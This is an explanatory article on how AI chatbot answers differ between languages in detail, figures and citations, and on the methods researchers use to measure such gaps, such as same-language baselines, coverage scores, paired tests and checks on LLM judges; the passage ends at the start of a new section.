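# Differences between languages in the detail, figures and citations of AI answers

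## Three ways the same question can get different answers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then writes answers to prompts, the questions or instructions that users type. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on LLMs and accept prompts in dozens of languages. The same question may get a detailed answer with sources in one language and a less detailed answer, or one with a different figure, in another. Researchers study these differences by varying the prompt language, the language in which they ask the question, and comparing the answers.

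This example, including the medicine and figures, is invented to show what these studies look for. Someone asks a chatbot in English how much of a certain painkiller an adult can take. It answers 500 to 1,000 mg every six hours, up to 4,000 mg a day, and half that for anyone with liver disease. It includes a working link to a medicines agency's leaflet that gives the same figures. Someone else asks the same question in Turkish. The chatbot gives the same dose every six hours but a daily limit of 6,000 mg, and it doesn't mention liver disease or cite a source.

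The missing line about liver disease is a difference in *detail*, meaning how much of what a full answer needs is there. An omission can leave every remaining sentence true, so it isn't an error in the ordinary sense, and a reader who has only the Turkish reply can't tell that anything is missing. Length is a poor measure of detail because an answer can be long from repetition, and languages differ in how many words they need.

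The daily limit is a matter of *numerical accuracy*, which covers doses, dates, percentages, sums of money and their units. Wrong numbers are easy to miss because the sentences around them still read normally. In the example, a careful reader could catch the error because four doses of 1,000 mg add up to 4,000 mg, not 6,000 mg, but there is no such clue for most wrong numbers.

*Citation reliability* is whether the sources in an answer exist and support the claims they are cited for. An answer can fail by citing nothing, as the Turkish reply does, or by including a fabricated citation, a reference to a work or page that does not exist. It can also link to a real page that does not contain the claim. This is a failure of citation support, and it is the hardest to notice because the link works.

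An answer can do well on one of the three properties and badly on another. It may include every exception and figure but cite no sources, and a short answer with one good link may be more useful than a long one with five bad links. An answer can also fall short on several properties at once. *Found in Translation* (2025), a paper on measuring agreement between languages, gives the example of a science question in English and Hindi, where the Hindi answer is both incomplete and wrong. A single quality score would show that the Hindi answer is worse, but wouldn't distinguish what it leaves out from what it gets wrong.

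### Training text and chance

An LLM gets its abilities from being trained to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. Much of that text comes from the web, where some languages are much better represented than others. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of the world's speakers with its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. English has 18.5% of speakers and 42.1% of pages. For Chinese the figures are 14.3% and 5.6%, and for Arabic 4.1% and 0.7%.

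The text used to train models may contain a higher share of English than the web does. Meta's Llama 2 is one of the few models whose developer has published a breakdown by language, and about 90% of its training documents were in English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates the breakdown for other models by having each one generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and identifying the language of each passage. The method assumes that a model without a prompt produces languages in roughly the proportions it was trained on. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). By this estimate, the widely used open-weight models, which anyone can download, were trained on text with a much higher share of English than Common Crawl has.

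The method needs a model that has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot, so it can't be applied to the products most people use. Little public information exists about the mix of languages in those products' training text. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers publish summaries of their training content, with an entry for language. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* the entry reads "Multilingual, with strong English coverage", followed by a mention of substantial representation for EU official languages and others. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes its languages as "representative of the internet in general". Neither entry contains a percentage. Attributing a gap between two languages in these chatbots to their training text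 is therefore an inference, though often a reasonable one.

Researchers call languages with plenty of digital text for training and search *high-resource*, and those with little *low-resource*. Having many speakers does not make a language high-resource. Javanese has tens of millions, but mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text, contains very little Javanese compared with its 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. The text for lower-resource languages in such collections is also much noisier than the English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The labels are relative. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared answers in English with answers in German, Turkish and Chinese, and treated all three as lower-resourced,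 although German has little text only in comparison with English.

A difference in how much text each language has on a subject could produce the Turkish reply in the example. If the warning about liver disease appeared in thousands of English pages and only a handful of Turkish ones, the model would have to use in Turkish a fact it had learned mostly from English, and it might not. English can be at a disadvantage too, since the facts about a local radio station in Bangladesh may exist almost entirely in Bengali.

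But chance could also have produced the Turkish reply. An LLM writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks at random among the more likely ones, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose the question is asked ten times in English, and three of the answers leave out the warning about liver disease. One Turkish answer without the warning is then hardly evidence that the language caused the omission. Comparing languages therefore requires a *same-language baseline*, which measures how much answers differ when the question is repeated in one language. Differences between languages have to exceed that baseline to indicate a language effect.

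Experimenters can remove most of the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time. Schlicht and colleagues did this. It makes an experiment easier to repeat, but the experimenter then sees only one answer per question, and a slightly different wording might have produced another. Translating a question changes its wording as well as its language, so the fairest baseline may be the same question in two English phrasings. People who use a public chatbot generally cannot adjust this setting, and the company may replace the model at any time.

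### Closed-book answers and retrieval

A *closed-book answer* comes only from what the model learned in training. The model generates any references the same way as the rest of its text, using patterns of author, title and journal, which is how fabricated citations arise. A closed-book answer also can't include changes made after the model's knowledge cut-off. Google gives January 2025 as the cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro, which it put on the EU market that November. Without outside sources, the model cannot reproduce a dosing limit that a regulator changed between those dates.

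In *retrieval*, the system fetches documents, often by web search, and adds their text to the prompt along with the question. The model then uses both to write its answer. The links in such an answer usually work, since the system has just opened the pages, but the pages may not support the claims.

Searching the web before answering does not remove the language problem, because language matters at each step. The system has to write its search query in some language. The search engine then has to find relevant pages, and far more websites are in English than in any other language. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. (W3Techs counts sites and Common Crawl counts pages, so their figures for English may differ.) If the search returns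 pages in several languages, the model may favor those in the language of the question, which is called *query-language preference*. Finally, the model has to write the answer in the user's language, and it can get a figure wrong in doing so.

If both replies about the painkiller were closed-book, the 6,000 mg figure came from the model. If both used retrieval, the model may have copied the figure accurately from a bad Turkish web page, in which case a better model would have copied it too. Closed-book experiments can't show how a chatbot with web search will perform, and auditing a chatbot with web search isn't enough by itself to separate the model's errors from the search engine's.

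### Agreement and correctness

*Cross-language consistency* is the degree to which answers in two languages agree, whether or not they are accurate. If the English reply had also contained the 6,000 mg limit, the two answers would have been consistent on that point and dangerous in both languages. For this reason, *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced an early measure of consistency that was independent of accuracy.

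A model can have equal accuracy in two languages without answering the same questions correctly in both. If it gets 30 of 100 questions right in English and 30 right in Turkish, the 30 may be the same questions, or they may not overlap at all. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) gives this as a reason to look at consistency as well as average scores, while noting that a model can also be "consistently wrong".

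Many studies measure consistency because it is easier than measuring accuracy. Checking accuracy requires a reference answer in every language, which in medicine takes specialists. Schlicht and colleagues had verified answers only in English and German, so they compared the models' answers with one another. A common shortcut is to treat the English answer as the standard and score the others by how well they match it, as *Found in Translation* does. A correct Hindi answer then loses marks if the English one is wrong. On open questions, a Hindi answer also loses marks for making different but equally sound points.

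Sometimes answers differ because the correct answer depends on the country. National health policies differ, and Schlicht and colleagues point out that treatment for some conditions, such as depression, can vary too. Emergency numbers, voting ages and tax return deadlines also depend on where the person is. Units and packaging can make identical answers look different. For example, "eight tablets" and "sixteen tablets" are the same daily limit if one country's pharmacies sell 500 mg tablets and the other's sell 250 mg. Even the 6,000 mg in the invented example would need rechecking if Turkey's regulator had set a different limit.

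The language of a question doesn't always show which country's rules apply. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles, so a model that answers with Spain's rules is guessing. Researchers can deal with this by naming the country in the question, using only facts that are the same everywhere, or marking each answer against the rules of the place it concerns. Otherwise, their count of inconsistencies will include some answers that should differ.

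### Parallel and locally sourced questions

*Parallel questions* are questions translated into several languages and meant to differ only in language. Schlicht and colleagues translated English health questions into Turkish and Chinese with Google Translate, and native speakers on the team then reviewed 50 in each language. They found 98% of the Chinese translations and 84% of the Turkish satisfactory, so about eight of the 50 Turkish questions had problems. One suggested fix was to replace "pig meat" with *sucuk*, a sausage familiar in Turkey, which would make the question more natural for Turkish readers but also change its meaning.

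A more basic limit is that most parallel question sets are translated from English and keep the original subject matter. MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, includes questions on US history and US law, which remain questions about the United States in any translation. A model could do well on them in Bengali and still be of little help with what Bengali speakers want to know.

Researchers write *locally sourced questions* separately for each language, using local material. For MultiLoKo, which covers 31 languages, Hupkes and Bogoychev started with the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (global, such as YouTube), and the team dropped topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language about the remaining topics. The content of these questions differs between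 languages, so if a model scores lower in Khmer than in French, its Khmer may be weaker or the Khmer questions may be harder.

Hupkes and Bogoychev avoided part of this problem by having people translate every local set into English, and the English set into the other 30 languages. For Bengali, for example, the translations allow four comparisons.

| Comparison | What changes | What a gap can mean |
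|---|---|---|
| Questions from English material, in English and in Bengali | Language | The model handles this material better in one of the languages |
| Questions from Bengali material, in Bengali and in English | Language | The same, for topics local to Bengali speakers |
| Bengali and English material, both in Bengali | Content | A translated test misjudges how the model does on local topics |
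| Bengali material in Bengali, English material in English | Language and content | Weaker Bengali, harder questions, or both |

Only the first two rows can show that the same question gets a different answer because of its language. Their results may be opposite, because each row starts from material that one of the languages probably covers better. The last row is closest to daily life, where Bengali speakers ask about Bengali matters and English speakers about English ones, but it is also the row where it is hardest to tell why one group got worse answers.

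## How the differences are measured

Most studies that compare languages follow the same steps. Researchers write a set of questions, translate them and check the translations, fix the model's settings, ask each question several times, grade the answers and compare the grades. An error at any step can produce a false difference between languages or hide a real one.

### Asking the questions

Even published question sets contain mistakes. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, found wrong reference answers and mistranslations in an existing multilingual collection of facts. To build a corrected set from it, Manev rechecked the facts against Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, translated the questions with the machine translator DeepL and reviewed every entry by hand. This work needs someone fluent in each language, so the corrected set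 covers only six languages.

When a prompt is translated, the names in it need checking as well as the sentences. For *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write biographies of national leaders in nine languages. GPT-4 translated the prompt, a single short sentence, and native speakers checked it. Each leader's name also had to be written in scripts such as Korean and Bengali. The team took spellings from linked Wikipedia pages or from GPT-4, and native speakers checked a sample. If a name is misspelled in Korean, the model may write about somebody else, and its errors will then look like poor performance in Korean.

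Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, since the answer letters are the same in every language. Manev rejected them because listing the options lets a model select an answer it would not have produced on its own. Chatbot users also rarely supply options.

Only the language should change between two runs, so researchers have to keep the model's version, temperature, hidden instructions and access to web search the same. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (April 2026) collected all its answers from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a single week. Its findings apply only to that version, but researchers who asked in English in April and in French in June might compare two different models without knowing it. Length limits can also favor one language. A cap of 300 tokens cuts answers off sooner in a language whose words the model splits into more tokens,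 and researchers may then mistake the missing text for a lack of knowledge.

Manev asked each question ten times at each of two temperatures, choosing one of five wordings at random each time, and used the frequency of an answer as an estimate of its probability. The estimate is rough because ten tries are few. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten tries, so its absence in one language is weak evidence of a difference between languages.

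### Grading in the original language or in English

Native speakers can grade each answer in its original language. They notice ambiguous sentences, wrong medical terms, and advice that doesn't fit local practice. But the work is slow and expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) spent about $4 checking each short biography in *FActScore*, and those were in English, for which graders are easy to find.

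Spanish and Bengali answers, for example, usually have different graders. If the Spanish graders are stricter, Spanish answers score lower even when they are equally good. High agreement within each language doesn't rule this out, because two lenient graders can agree as readily as two strict ones. Bilingual graders who mark answers in both languages would help, as would adding translated copies of the same few answers to every language's batch to see whether they get the same marks.

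The alternative is to translate every answer into English and grade it there, a method that *Found in Translation* calls "Translate then Evaluate". The same grader can then mark all the answers, and automatic graders tend to work best in English. But the translation system can affect the grades. It may turn a confusing Hindi sentence into a clear English one, hiding a problem that a Hindi reader would have had. It can also add errors. Shafayat and colleagues decided against Google Translate after a preliminary test in which it did not keep a person's gender consistent throughout a biography.

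They also tested how much their translation step changed the scores. They took English biographies that people had already graded, used GPT-4 to translate them into eight languages, and ran the translations through their grading system, which uses GPT-3.5 to translate them back into English. The correlation between the system's scores and the human grades was 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 for the original English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored the Chinese versions 0.040 too low on average and the Swahili ones 0.015 too high. These errors are small, but a gap of 0.05 between Chinese and Swahili could come entirely from the grading. Individual biographies varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the method is usable for averages but poor for single answers.

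That test used careful translations of English prose, but a model's own Swahili may be clumsier and harder to translate. In *Found in Translation*, native speakers of ten languages compared models' actual answers with their English translations and rated how much of the information survived. The average was 4.26 out of 5, which suggests that translation generally preserves most of the information, although a rating of 4 doesn't show whether the missing part was a passing remark or an important detail such as a dose.

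*Found in Translation* also reports a round-trip test, in which English answers were translated into another language and back, and an automatic grader compared the result with the original. A perfect system would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. The actual method translates only once, which probably introduces less error, so these scores may be pessimistic. Even so, translation alone put Tamil 0.08 below Spanish in this test, without any difference in how the model answers in the two languages.

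### Detail: claims, precision and coverage

Long answers usually mix correct and incorrect information, and single sentences often do too. Min and colleagues found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both information that their source supported and information that it did not. Their method, FActScore, therefore splits an answer into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, so that a grader can check each one separately.

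The invented English answer about the painkiller gave the dose as 500 to 1,000 mg every six hours, up to 4,000 mg a day, and half that for anyone with liver disease. It splits into claims about the single dose, the interval, the daily limit and the limit for people with liver disease. The last claim needs care because "half that" means nothing on its own. Whoever splits the text has to write "at most 2,000 mg a day" and could easily halve the single dose by mistake.

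Min and colleagues applied the procedure to biographies of 183 people. A model drafted a list of claims from each biography, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators marked each claim as irrelevant, supported by English Wikipedia or not supported. The score is *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Irrelevant claims lower the score, and the calculation excludes refusals to answer.

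Leaving out refusals affects a comparison between languages when a model refuses more in one than in another. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for 100 biographies in each of three languages. It declined 27 times in Spanish and wrote one irrelevant biography, while in Bengali it declined three times and wrote 29 irrelevant ones. The team scored only the relevant biographies, so the scores don't reflect this difference.

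Precision says nothing about omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledged. A model can raise its score by writing less and keeping to what is safe. A separate measure, *coverage*, is the share of the facts a complete answer needs that the answer contains. Computer scientists usually call it recall. In the definition in *LongRecall* (2025), an answer covers a fact if one or more of its claims, taken together, imply it. Here is an invented pair of answers to a question that needs 15 facts:

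| | English answer | Turkish answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 10 |
| Correct claims | 18 | 9 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Needed facts covered, out of 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Coverage | 80% | 40% |

The two answers are equally precise, but the English one covers twice as many of the facts the reader needed. Its 18 correct claims cover only 12 needed facts because some are irrelevant or repeat others. It also contains two wrong claims, against one in the Turkish answer, so counting errors without adjusting for length would make the English answer look worse. Some studies combine precision and coverage in their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is about 85% for the English answer and 55% for the Turkish. A single score is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether the Turkish answer was incomplete or wrong.

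Coverage is measured against a list of what a complete answer needs, so it depends on who makes the list. Specialists can be paid to write it. *Found in Translation* uses the English answer as the list. It measures precision by checking the claims in the translated Hindi answer against the English one, and coverage by checking the English claims against the Hindi answer. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build the list from documents that they retrieve for each question. They criticize an earlier shortcut that set the required number of facts at the median number of claims in several models' answers, because that number depends on how much the models write rather than on what the question needs. Retrieved documents avoid this problem, but if they are all in English, the list will contain whatever English sources emphasize.

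FActScore gives every claim the same weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates this assumption. For the painkiller, the warning about liver disease would count as much as the color of the tablets. Jafari and colleagues instead use a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 on both its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, then rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight. Suppose the two ratings count equally, three of the 15 facts get 5 on both, and the other 12 get 2 on both. The weights are then 1 and 0.25, for a total of 6. Two Turkish answers that each cover six facts both have 40% coverage without weights. With weights, the coverage is 63% for an answer that includes the three top-rated facts and 25% for one that includes none of them.

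*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that even a weighted list of claims cannot represent order or grouping. First-aid instructions that contain every step but in the wrong order would get full marks.

These procedures have further problems outside English. Kim and colleagues tested how well models split texts into claims. GPT-3.5 made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali, while GPT-4 made 0.08 and 0.14. The errors in Bengali and Arabic included claims that were not in the original text. A model can therefore score lower in Bengali because of claims that the grading software added.

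Scores also depend on the source used to check claims. "Not supported" means that the grader did not find the claim in the source, but the claim may still be true. When Kim and colleagues let annotators check the same biographies against all of Wikipedia in the relevant language instead of a single page, scores rose by about three points on average. Bengali Wikipedia has so little content that the English edition was a better source even for local Bengali figures. Shafayat and colleagues checked all nine languages against English Wikipedia, which makes the scores comparable, but only for people whom English Wikipedia covers well.

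*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to test the whole procedure by checking a text against itself. Every claim should be supported, but the score is not always 100%. Running this test in each language would give some idea of how much of a gap between languages comes from the grading.

### Figures

To compare figures, a program has to find the right one in each answer and put them all in the same form. Languages write numbers differently, which complicates the second step. Turkish and German separate thousands with a point, where English uses a comma, so "4.000 mg" in a Turkish answer means four thousand. A script written for English would read it as four and record an error of 99.9% for a correct answer. Hindi speakers count large numbers in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million), and the German word *Billion* means a million million. Thai texts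 often give years in the Buddhist calendar, in which 2026 is 2569. Bengali and Arabic have their own digits. The program also has to convert units and keep a range such as "500 to 1,000 mg" as a range.

Once the figures are in the same form, the usual measure is *relative error*, the difference between the answer and the correct value divided by the correct value. The invented Turkish limit of 6,000 mg, where the right figure is 4,000 mg, has a relative error of 50%. Dividing by the correct value lets researchers compare errors in doses with errors in populations. Errors in dates need to be counted in years or days instead, because their relative error is tiny and depends on the calendar. Moving an event from 1945 to 1950 gives a relative error of about 0.3%, and even less in the Buddhist calendar. For percentages, the researcher has to say which measure applies, because an answer of 6% where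 the correct value is 4% is off by two percentage points but has a relative error of 50%.

Averages of relative errors can mislead. If nine answers are exact and the tenth is ten times too high, the mean error is 90% and the median is zero. The tenth answer has an error of 900%, but an answer ten times too low, which may be just as harmful, has an error of only 90%. The median and the share of answers within some tolerance, such as 5%, together describe the errors better.

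Asking a model the same question repeatedly produces a spread of answers. *Jensen-Shannon distance* measures how far apart two such spreads are. In an invented example, a model is asked for the citizenship of the chess champion Boris Spassky, who had both Russian and French citizenship. In English, it answers "Russia" 90% of the time and "France" 10%. In Spanish, it gives each answer half the time. Both answers are correct, so a count of errors would show no difference between the languages.

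The calculation starts by averaging the two distributions, which gives 70% for Russia and 30% for France. It then measures how far each language's distribution is from that average. For every answer, one takes the base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability in that language divided by its average probability, multiplies by the probability in that language, and adds up the results:

English: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168

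Spanish: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126

The mean of the two is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.147 bits. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, 0.383. With base-2 logarithms, both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some papers report the divergence and others the distance, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will badly misjudge the gap between the distributions.

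Manev uses the distance to compare languages on facts such as capitals, occupations and religions. GPT-5.1 first converts each answer into a standard English form, since otherwise *Francia* and "France" would count as different answers. Manev notes that some of these conversions may be wrong. The measure suits categories better than quantities because it doesn't account for how close two answers are. A change from 4,000 mg to 4,001 mg gives the same distance as a change from 4,000 mg to 40,000 mg.

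Small samples also push the distance above zero. If a model splits nine to one between two answers in one set of ten tries and eight to two in the next, the distance between the sets is 0.12, even though both are in the same language.

### Citations

The checks on a citation form a ladder in which each step demands more than the one before.

| Check | How to do it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
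| The answer cites a source | Count answers with at least one reference or link | The source may be invented |
| The link works | Open it | The page may be about something else |
| The work exists | Search for it in library databases or on the web | The author, year or journal may be wrong |
| The details are correct | Compare them with the database entry | The work may not contain the claim |
| The source supports the claim | Read the relevant passage | The source itself may be wrong |

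The second step does not apply to references without links. The first four checks are easy to automate, but the last requires a person or model that can read both the answer and the source. This is harder when the two are in different languages, such as when a Turkish answer cites an English page. Readers of that answer may also be unable to check the source themselves, even if the citation passes every test.

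Automatic checks tend not to separate whether a cited work exists from whether its details are correct. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked academic references from ten models against three databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Each reference could get up to 100 points for matching a database entry: 60 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It counted as confirmed if it scored 80 or more. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80, so a confirmed reference points to a real work but may still contain errors.

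The title score depends on how many words the two titles share. If a model translated the title of a real Turkish article into English, the two titles would share few words and the article would probably count as fabricated. Naser used a model with web search to look up a sample of 75 references that the databases had not confirmed, and it found that eight were real. If the databases list a smaller share of Turkish articles than of English ones, real references will be counted as fabricated more often in Turkish, and part of any gap in fabricated citations would come from the databases.

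Researchers can also compare the websites a chatbot cites in each language. They usually use *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of sites that both answers cite divided by the number that either cites. If the English answer cites six sites and the Turkish one cites four, with two in common, there are eight different sites and the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. Even if the English answer cited all four of the Turkish answer's sites, the overlap would be 4/6, or 0.67. Researchers also have to decide whether to count the English and Turkish editions of Wikipedia as the same site.

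A low overlap in sources between languages is not a fault in itself, since a reader asking about Turkish tax law needs Turkish sites. It also does not show a language effect without a comparison, because rewording a question in English can change the sources too. For this reason, *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines with paraphrases as well as translations.

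### Telling a language effect from chance

Researchers can get a same-language baseline by repeating an identical question or by rewording it. Repeating the question shows the effect of random sampling. Rewording it adds the effect of wording, which a translation also changes.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the step-by-step reasoning that models wrote for the same question in different languages and, as a control, for two English wordings of it. In every combination of model and question set, the two English versions agreed more closely with each other than the English and foreign-language versions did. This is good evidence that language made a difference beyond wording. However, the study used only one English paraphrase per question and didn't repeat identical prompts, so the control can't show how much of the variation within English was chance.

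The baseline also needs to include how often two answers in the other language agree. In the Spassky example, two English answers agree 82% of the time (both "Russia" in 81% of pairs and both "France" in 1%). An English answer and a Spanish one agree 50% of the time, but so do two Spanish answers, so much of the 32-point gap comes from the model's instability in Spanish. The average of the English and Spanish baselines is 66%, and the 16 points between that and 50% are a better estimate of how far the languages differ.

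Sometimes the result depends on how many correct answers the researcher requires. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of models' knowledge of mythology, tested whether prompting in a second language brings out facts that English prompts miss. It compared ten English prompts with a mixed set of five English and five local-language prompts. Both sets had ten prompts because more tries give more chances of a correct answer. When one correct answer in ten was enough, the mixed set succeeded on 50% of items and the English set on 45%. When at least six of the ten had to be correct, the mixed set succeeded on 13% and the English set on 17%. A paper that reported only one of these results would give the wrong impression.

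Researchers also test whether a measured gap could have arisen by chance. Parallel questions allow a *paired test*, which compares the two answers to each question instead of the two overall averages. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in English and 60 in Turkish. If 12 questions are correct only in English and two only in Turkish, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If 30 are correct only in English and 20 only in Turkish, the totals are the same, but a split this uneven would arise by chance about 20% of the time. For scores on a scale, researchers can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly go in one direction. Manev used it to test whether changes to a model had brought its English answers closer to its answers in another language.

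Two mistakes make the results of paired tests look stronger than they are. One is to count ten questions asked 20 times each as 200 separate questions. Repeats of a question share its peculiarities, so the researcher should average them before running the test. The other is to ignore the number of comparisons. If a study compares 30 languages with English and accepts a 5% chance of error each time, it will produce one or two false alarms on average, even if language makes no difference.

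Comparisons of consistency across languages also need to control for accuracy. Two correct answers to the same question almost always agree, so a more accurate model will look more consistent for that reason alone. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore groups pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct, and controls for these groups when comparing methods. Pairs in which both answers are wrong are especially useful. If the English and Turkish answers contain the same wrong date, the model has probably learned one wrong fact and uses it in both languages.

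### Checking the graders

All of this assumes that the grades are reliable, which is usually tested by checking whether two graders agree. Simple agreement can overstate reliability because graders sometimes agree by chance. If two people each mark 90 of 100 claims as correct at random, they will still agree on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two graders who each mark 90 of the 100 claims as correct and agree on 86 have a kappa of (86 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.22, which is low. If each had marked half the claims as correct, chance agreement would be 50 and the same 86 would give a kappa of 0.72.

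Min and colleagues report that their English annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues give kappas of 0.80 for Spanish, 0.73 for Arabic and 0.80 for Bengali, which suggests that native speakers can check claims about equally reliably in all three languages. The percentages and kappas are not comparable, because kappa corrects for agreement by chance.

LLM judges, the language models that grade other models' answers, do less well. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges the same content in many languages and measured how consistent their verdicts were. It used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, and counted each language as one rater. GPT-4o, the best judge, scored at most 0.54 on a yes-or-no task and 0.32 when it had to give a grade. Newer models may be more consistent than these older ones,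 but a judge's weaknesses still affect the results of any study that uses it.

*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports accuracy alongside kappa because a judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong in all of them. Its basic judge had its highest kappa, 0.55, on a set of exam questions, where it was right only 56% of the time. On a set of short stories, it was right 74% of the time with a kappa of 0.24.

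Measurement errors distort a comparison most when they are larger in one language than in the other. If 20% of the claims are wrong in both English and Bengali, but the judge catches 90% of the wrong claims in English and only 60% in Bengali, the study will report error rates of 18% and 12%, and the Bengali answers will appear more accurate. Kim and colleagues found biases of this sort when they compared four LLM judges with native speakers. GPT-4's scores were too high and Gemini Pro's were too low, while Mistral's were close to the human scores in Spanish and Arabic but far too harsh in Bengali.

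Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if they know how frequent those errors are in each language. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) trained a model to mark false passages in 30 languages. For each language, they measured the share of marked text that was actually false and the share of all false text that the model marked. If the model marks 100 words, 60% of them correctly, and finds half of all false words, the true number is about 60 divided by 0.5, or 120. Dividing that number by the length of the answers gives a rate.

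The correction's accuracy depends on its test data. Human annotators marked errors in five of the languages. For the other 25, the team relied on errors that GPT-4 had deliberately inserted, which are easier to find. In German, the detector's F1 score was 89.5 on GPT-4's errors and 65.0 on the human annotations. The team nevertheless found similar corrected rates with either kind of data in the five languages where it could compare them. That is plausible, since the correction uses the ratio of the two shares, which changes little if both fall together. However, all five are high-resource languages, so the comparison can't show whether the same holds for the others.

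Many researchers do not check their judges this thoroughly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers in which LLM judges graded text in several languages or in a language other than English. Eight did not compare the judge with any human grades or reference answers, and ten relied on GPT models alone. Some of the 23 that made a comparison did not do so in all their languages. In one case, researchers built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

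## Tests with short factual questions

In a short factual test, researchers ask a model for a name, date or number and compare its reply with a reference answer. Grading takes little effort, so these tests cover more languages and models than other kinds of study. The models normally answer without looking anything up.

### Separating language from topic

Hupkes and Bogoychev gave 11 models half of the locally sourced questions in MultiLoKo, 250 for each of its 31 languages. They set the temperature to zero and told the models to reply with only the answer. A reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer after software had removed punctuation and introductory phrases.

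The three best models had almost the same average: 34.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 34.3% for Llama 3.1 405B and 34.0% for GPT-4o. Newer models would probably score higher. The gap between a model's best and worst language was 35 points for Gemini, 39 for Llama and 49 for GPT-4o. These gaps reflect differences in topic as well as language. Tagalog, for example, had the second-highest average of all 31 languages, perhaps because its questions were easier.

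MultiLoKo includes English translations of its local questions, so models can be tested on the same questions in both languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev define the *mother tongue effect* as a model's score on local questions in the local language minus its score on the same questions in English. It averaged 6.1 points for Gemini, 6.4 for Llama and 3.1 for GPT-4o. The models therefore did better on average in the local language, even though English is usually their strongest. Models seem to recall a fact more easily in the language in which people mostly write about it, such as Swedish for a fact about a Swedish singer.

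The effect varied a lot between languages, ranging for Gemini from 10 points in favor of English to 16 in favor of the local language. When the researchers ranked the question sets from easiest to hardest, the Bengali set came 26th in Bengali but 4th in English, and the Hindi set came 14th in Hindi but 5th in English. The models were probably weaker in Bengali and Hindi, because the questions themselves were not unusually hard. The Russian set moved the other way, from 7th in Russian to 21st in English.

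Scores also varied by topic. When GPT-4o answered in the local language, its scores on local questions and on questions translated from English differed by as much as 22 points. Which set had the higher score depended on the language.

Grading can produce a false language effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the largest mother tongue effect, 24 points, because it answered the English questions in a format that the grading software could not read. Hupkes and Bogoychev excluded it from the comparison. Other chat models also strayed from the required format, especially in English, so a little of their mother tongue effect may have the same cause. Format probably does not explain most of their effect, because more lenient grading revealed no new patterns.

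### When the local language beats English

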